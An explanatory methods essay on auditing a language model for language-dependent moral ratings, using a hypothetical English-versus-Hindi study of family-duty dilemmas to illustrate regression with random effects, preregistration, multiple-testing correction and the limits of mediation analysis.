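In a hypothetical audit, a researcher writes 60 dilemmas about family obligations. A model rates how acceptable it is for the person in each story to put their own wishes first, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The researcher words the question in five ways, and two translators independently translate everything into Hindi. Each of the three versions, one English and two Hindi, appears with and without the sentence "I am from India", and with an instruction to reason in either English or Hindi. Each combination of dilemma and wording therefore needs 12 prompts, for a total of 3,600 prompts, or 18,000 answers if the model answers each prompt five times. A smaller, additional set of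 prompts leaves out the reasoning instruction, because that instruction can itself change the answers.

### One regression for all the prompts

A single regression can estimate the effects together:

*y = β₀ + β₁H + β₂L + β₃HL + β₄R + β₅T + u_i + v_i H + w_j + z_j H + e*

Here *y* is one rating of dilemma *i* in wording *j*.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *β₀* | The average rating for English prompts without a country label |
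| *β₁H* | The change when an unlabeled prompt is in Hindi (*H* = 1) instead of English (*H* = 0) |
| *β₂L* | The change when an English prompt includes the label (*L* = 1) |
| *β₃HL* | How much the label alters the effect of Hindi |
| *β₄R* | The change when the model reasons in Hindi (*R* = ½) instead of English (*R* = −½) |
| *β₅T* | The difference between the second translator (*T* = ½) and the first (*T* = −½); *T* is 0 for English prompts |
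| *u_i* and *v_i H* | How far dilemma *i* departs from the average rating, and from the average effect of Hindi |
| *w_j* and *z_j H* | The same two departures for wording *j* |
| *e* | Everything else, including random variation between repeated answers |

Coding the translators as −½ and ½ makes *β₁* the effect of Hindi averaged over both translations. Coding them as 0 and 1 would make it the effect for the first translation alone. The equation assumes that reasoning in Hindi has the same effect on English and Hindi prompts. A researcher who doubts this can add the product *HR*, as Li and colleagues did in a similar regression.

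The departures for dilemmas and wordings are *random effects*, meaning that the regression treats the 60 dilemmas and five wordings as samples from the many the researcher could have written, and estimates how much they vary. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends treating items and wordings this way, but not models or temperatures, which researchers usually choose deliberately. Two translators are too few to estimate how much translators vary in general, so the results hold only for these two.

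Whether to treat items as random depends on what the researcher wants to know. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates performance on a fixed set of benchmark questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. A conclusion about family dilemmas in general needs the second kind of estimate, which has a wider confidence interval.

Leaving out the random effects can overstate how much evidence a small set of dilemmas provides. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* reports a robustness check in which answers to the same dilemma had an intraclass correlation of 0.27, meaning that about 27% of the variation lay between dilemmas. By the usual formula, 837 answers to ten dilemmas give about as much information as 36 independent answers for estimating an overall average. The paper's main result held after this correction. Comparing two languages on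 the same dilemmas cancels the baselines *u_i* but leaves the variation between dilemmas in the language effect, *v_i*.

More dilemmas can't make up for too few wordings either. Ignoring variation between repeated answers, the squared standard error of the gap is about

*σ_v²/I + σ_z²/J*,

for *I* dilemmas and *J* wordings, where *σ_v* and *σ_z* are the standard deviations of *v_i* and *z_j*. If these are 0.5 and 0.12, then 60 dilemmas with five wordings give a standard error of 0.08, while 600 dilemmas with one wording give 0.12. Messing's simulations found that ordinary 95% intervals became less reliable as items were added, because the error they ignored stayed the same size.

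If language models score the answers, the analysis also needs a term for the choice of judge model. In one safety benchmark, Messing attributed 43.8% of the variance in the overall result to differences between three judges, and less than 0.5% to prompt wording. A small pilot can show which source of error is largest in a particular study.

If the study includes several models, the researcher should either fit the regression to each one separately or let the effect of Hindi vary between them. Otherwise, opposite shifts in different models, like those Li and colleagues found for story language, cancel out.

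### What to fix in advance

A researcher who can rerun an experiment in minutes can easily keep changing it until the expected gap appears. Vaccaro (2026) demonstrated this danger in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* by testing models for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull an estimate towards it. She tried 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices, and found strong anchoring in some, none in others, and the reverse in still others.

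Vaccaro recommends preregistering the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome and the treatment of refusals. Researchers should also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in the pilot. She quotes economists who doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because nobody else can see the discarded attempts.

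For the invented audit, the plan would include these decisions:

- The primary contrast is the unlabeled gap between English and Hindi, averaged over both translations and all 60 dilemmas.
- There are two secondary tests: whether the label changes the gap, and whether the item-by-item shifts follow survey answers.
- A dilemma passes the comprehension check if the model answers at least 90% of the factual questions about it correctly in each language. Both secondary tests use only dilemmas that pass.
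- Refusals, evasions and unreadable answers count as missing, and the researcher calculates bounds for them.
- English and Hindi are the only languages, and the survey respondents come from the United States and India.

Choosing the languages in advance matters because a researcher who tests ten and reports the one with the largest gap will usually overestimate that gap. The plan also needs a correction for multiple tests. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises defining beforehand which tests the correction covers. Here it covers all three tests. Under Holm's method, the smallest p-value must be below .05/3, the next below .05/2 and the largest below .05, and testing stops at the first failure.

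A plan can also set conditions for skipping a test. Powdthavee had set a minimum level of agreement between raters who coded the models' reasoning. Agreement fell below that level, with kappas of 0.41 and 0.37, so he did not run the confirmatory test that depended on those codes.

Preregistration normally works because the data don't exist yet, but researchers can query a released model before registering a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the study for a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher could develop the audit on current models and treat those results as exploratory.

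### The audit from start to finish

The table shows how the estimated gap changes. In every row, half of the prompts ask for reasoning in one language and half in the other, so a difference in reasoning language can't produce these gaps.

| Analysis | English | Hindi | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 dilemmas, first translation | 3.60 | 3.00 | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) |
| All 60 dilemmas, both translations | 3.60 | 3.12 | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) |
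| The 45 dilemmas that pass the comprehension check | 3.58 | 3.20 | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.56) |
| The same 45, with "I am from India" | 3.16 | 3.06 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) |

The second translation alone gives a gap of 0.36, and averaging it with the first gives 0.48. For the 45 dilemmas, *β₁* is −0.38 and *β₂* is −0.42. The interaction, *β₃*, is +0.28, with a standard error of 0.10 and a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.48. The effect of reasoning in Hindi, *β₄*, is only −0.03.

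The model rates every English prompt about these 45 dilemmas but gives no usable answer to 5% of the Hindi ones, with or without the label. Replacing all the missing ratings with 5, then with 1, gives a range of 0.29 to 0.49 for the unlabeled gap and 0.00 to 0.20 for the labeled gap. Even in the least favorable case, the label reduces the gap by 0.09, although sampling error could explain a difference that small.

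Finally, the researcher asks Americans and Hindi speakers in India to rate the same 45 dilemmas. Their averages are 3.70 and 2.80. Across the dilemmas, the line that best predicts the model's shift *s* (Hindi minus English, without a label) from the difference between the two populations *h* (Indian minus American) is

*s = −0.11 + 0.30h*.

The slope has a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.50. The p-values are below .001 for the primary contrast, about .003 for the slope and about .005 for the interaction, so all three pass Holm's correction. The researcher could then write:

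The model rated putting one's own wishes first as less acceptable in Hindi than in English. On the 45 dilemmas it understood in both languages, the gap was 0.38 points. When the user claimed to be from India, the gap fell to 0.10 and may be zero. The more Indian and American respondents differed on a dilemma, the more the model's ratings shifted, by about 30% of that difference. The model probably treats Hindi partly as a sign that the user is Indian and adjusts its ratings toward Indian opinion.

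This conclusion doesn't establish where the model learned about Indian opinion. It also doesn't cover the 15 dilemmas that failed the comprehension check, although Hindi speakers will ask about such situations too.

### Why the reductions are not shares of the cause

It is tempting to say that translation caused 20% of the original gap, poor comprehension 17% and the model's guess about the user's country 47%. But these percentages depend on the order of the checks. Suppose the researcher had added the label first, while still using the first translation and all 60 dilemmas:

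| Reduction in the gap | Label added last | Label added first |
|---|---|---|
| Second translation | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Comprehension check | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Country label | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Remaining gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The data are the same, but the label now seems to explain 58% of the gap. This can happen when the routes interact. If the first translator chose an old-fashioned word for "duty", the word might make the user seem more traditional, and the label might override part of that impression. Whichever check comes first then removes the part of the gap that either check could remove.

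*When Do Covariates Matter?* (Gelbach, 2016) describes the same problem in economics, where researchers add control variables to a regression one at a time and treat each change in the result as the contribution of the variable just added. Gelbach proposes a decomposition that considers the variables together. This would remove the dependence on order for control variables, but the audit also changes its set of dilemmas.

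The gap fell from 0.48 to 0.38 only because the researcher dropped 15 dilemmas; none of the model's answers changed. The gap on those 15 was 0.78, perhaps because the model misunderstood them. But the dropped dilemmas might also involve customs on which Indians and Americans disagree most, such as several generations sharing a household. In that case, the comprehension check removed part of the cultural difference. To estimate the effect of comprehension, the researcher would have to help the model understand the same 15 dilemmas, for example by explaining the difficult terms, and ask again.

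### Why random prompts can't separate the routes

Assigning prompts at random shows how much the prompt language changes the answers overall. To divide that total effect among routes, researchers use *mediation analysis*, which studies how a cause works through an intermediate variable, or mediator. In the audit, one mediator is the model's guess about the user's country.

Language can affect a rating by changing the model's guess about the country. This effect is the difference between the rating the model gives a Hindi prompt and the rating it would give the same prompt if it guessed the country as it does from the English prompt. Ordinary prompts can't produce the second rating, because changing the guess requires changing the prompt.

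Stating the country measures a different quantity, the *controlled direct effect*, which is the effect of language when everyone claims to be from the same country. In the audit, this was 0.10 when everyone claimed to be from India. It might be 0.25 if everyone claimed to be American, which would make the reduction 0.13 instead of 0.28. Each reduction combines the effect of language through the guess with any interaction between language and country.

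*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) proves that researchers can estimate the mediated effect under an assumption called sequential ignorability. Roughly, the researcher must account for everything that influences both the mediator and the answer. A story about an arranged marriage could easily violate this assumption, because it may make the model more likely to guess India and also change its rating directly. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) points out that randomizing the mediator as well as the language is not enough. Such an experiment shows what happens when the researcher sets the country, but not when the model infers it.

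With an open model, a researcher can better isolate the effect of the user's country by changing only the part of the hidden state that represents it. This works only if the researcher can find that part and it represents nothing else that affects the answer.

### What each result implies for repair

| Result | Likely repair |
|---|---|
| The gap is no larger than the differences between wordings | None yet; add wordings before testing again |
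| The gap disappears with independent translations | Rewrite the items, and add some originally written in the other language |
| The gap occurs mainly on dilemmas the model misunderstands | Improve the model's command of the language, then retest the same dilemmas |
| Refusal rates differ, and the bounds include zero | Even out refusals, then measure the gap again |
| The gap depends on the reasoning language | Test a single reasoning language for all users, and check that it doesn't make advice worse |
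| The gap shrinks when the user states a country | Decide whether the model should adapt its advice to a country it has only guessed |
| The gap persists and follows the speakers' values | Decide whether answers should adapt to culture or stay constant |
| The gap persists but doesn't follow the speakers' values | Look for a cause in training; adapting to culture can't justify this gap |

Deciding whether a model's moral answers should vary by language or stay the same takes a moral judgment as well as evidence. One argument for varying them is that the right choice can depend on local circumstances. Someone who moves out against their parents' wishes may lose little in one place but lose their home, income and ties to relatives in another. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists reflecting "cultural norms and values" as part of what makes AI locally relevant.

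Answers that stay the same across languages aren't culturally neutral either. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports that when no society was named, four models' answers closely resembled their own descriptions of norms in the United States. A developer who makes answers the same in every language may therefore be spreading one country's norms, or a model's idea of them.

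Supporters of constant answers can reply that a common view can be wrong and that survey averages obscure disagreement. A young woman who asks in Hindi whether she may refuse an arranged marriage could get less support than if she had asked in English, and she wouldn't know it. Applying the same standard in every language would prevent this and make the model easier to audit.

OpenAI says localization may change an answer's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". Its *Model Spec* (2025) also says localization should never override the spec's principles above "guideline" level, except to comply with the law. But these rules don't settle how acceptable it is to disobey one's parents, since people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about that. One possible compromise is for a model to describe the likely consequences for a particular user while applying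 the same moral standard to everyone, although people who see family duty as part of morality would not accept that standard as neutral.

Even a developer who favors adaptation has reason not to base it on language alone. In the audit, an Indian who writes in English without mentioning a country gets the English rating of 3.58, while one who writes in Hindi gets 3.20. Asking users about their circumstances would treat the two more equally and let them say if they disagree with the people around them.
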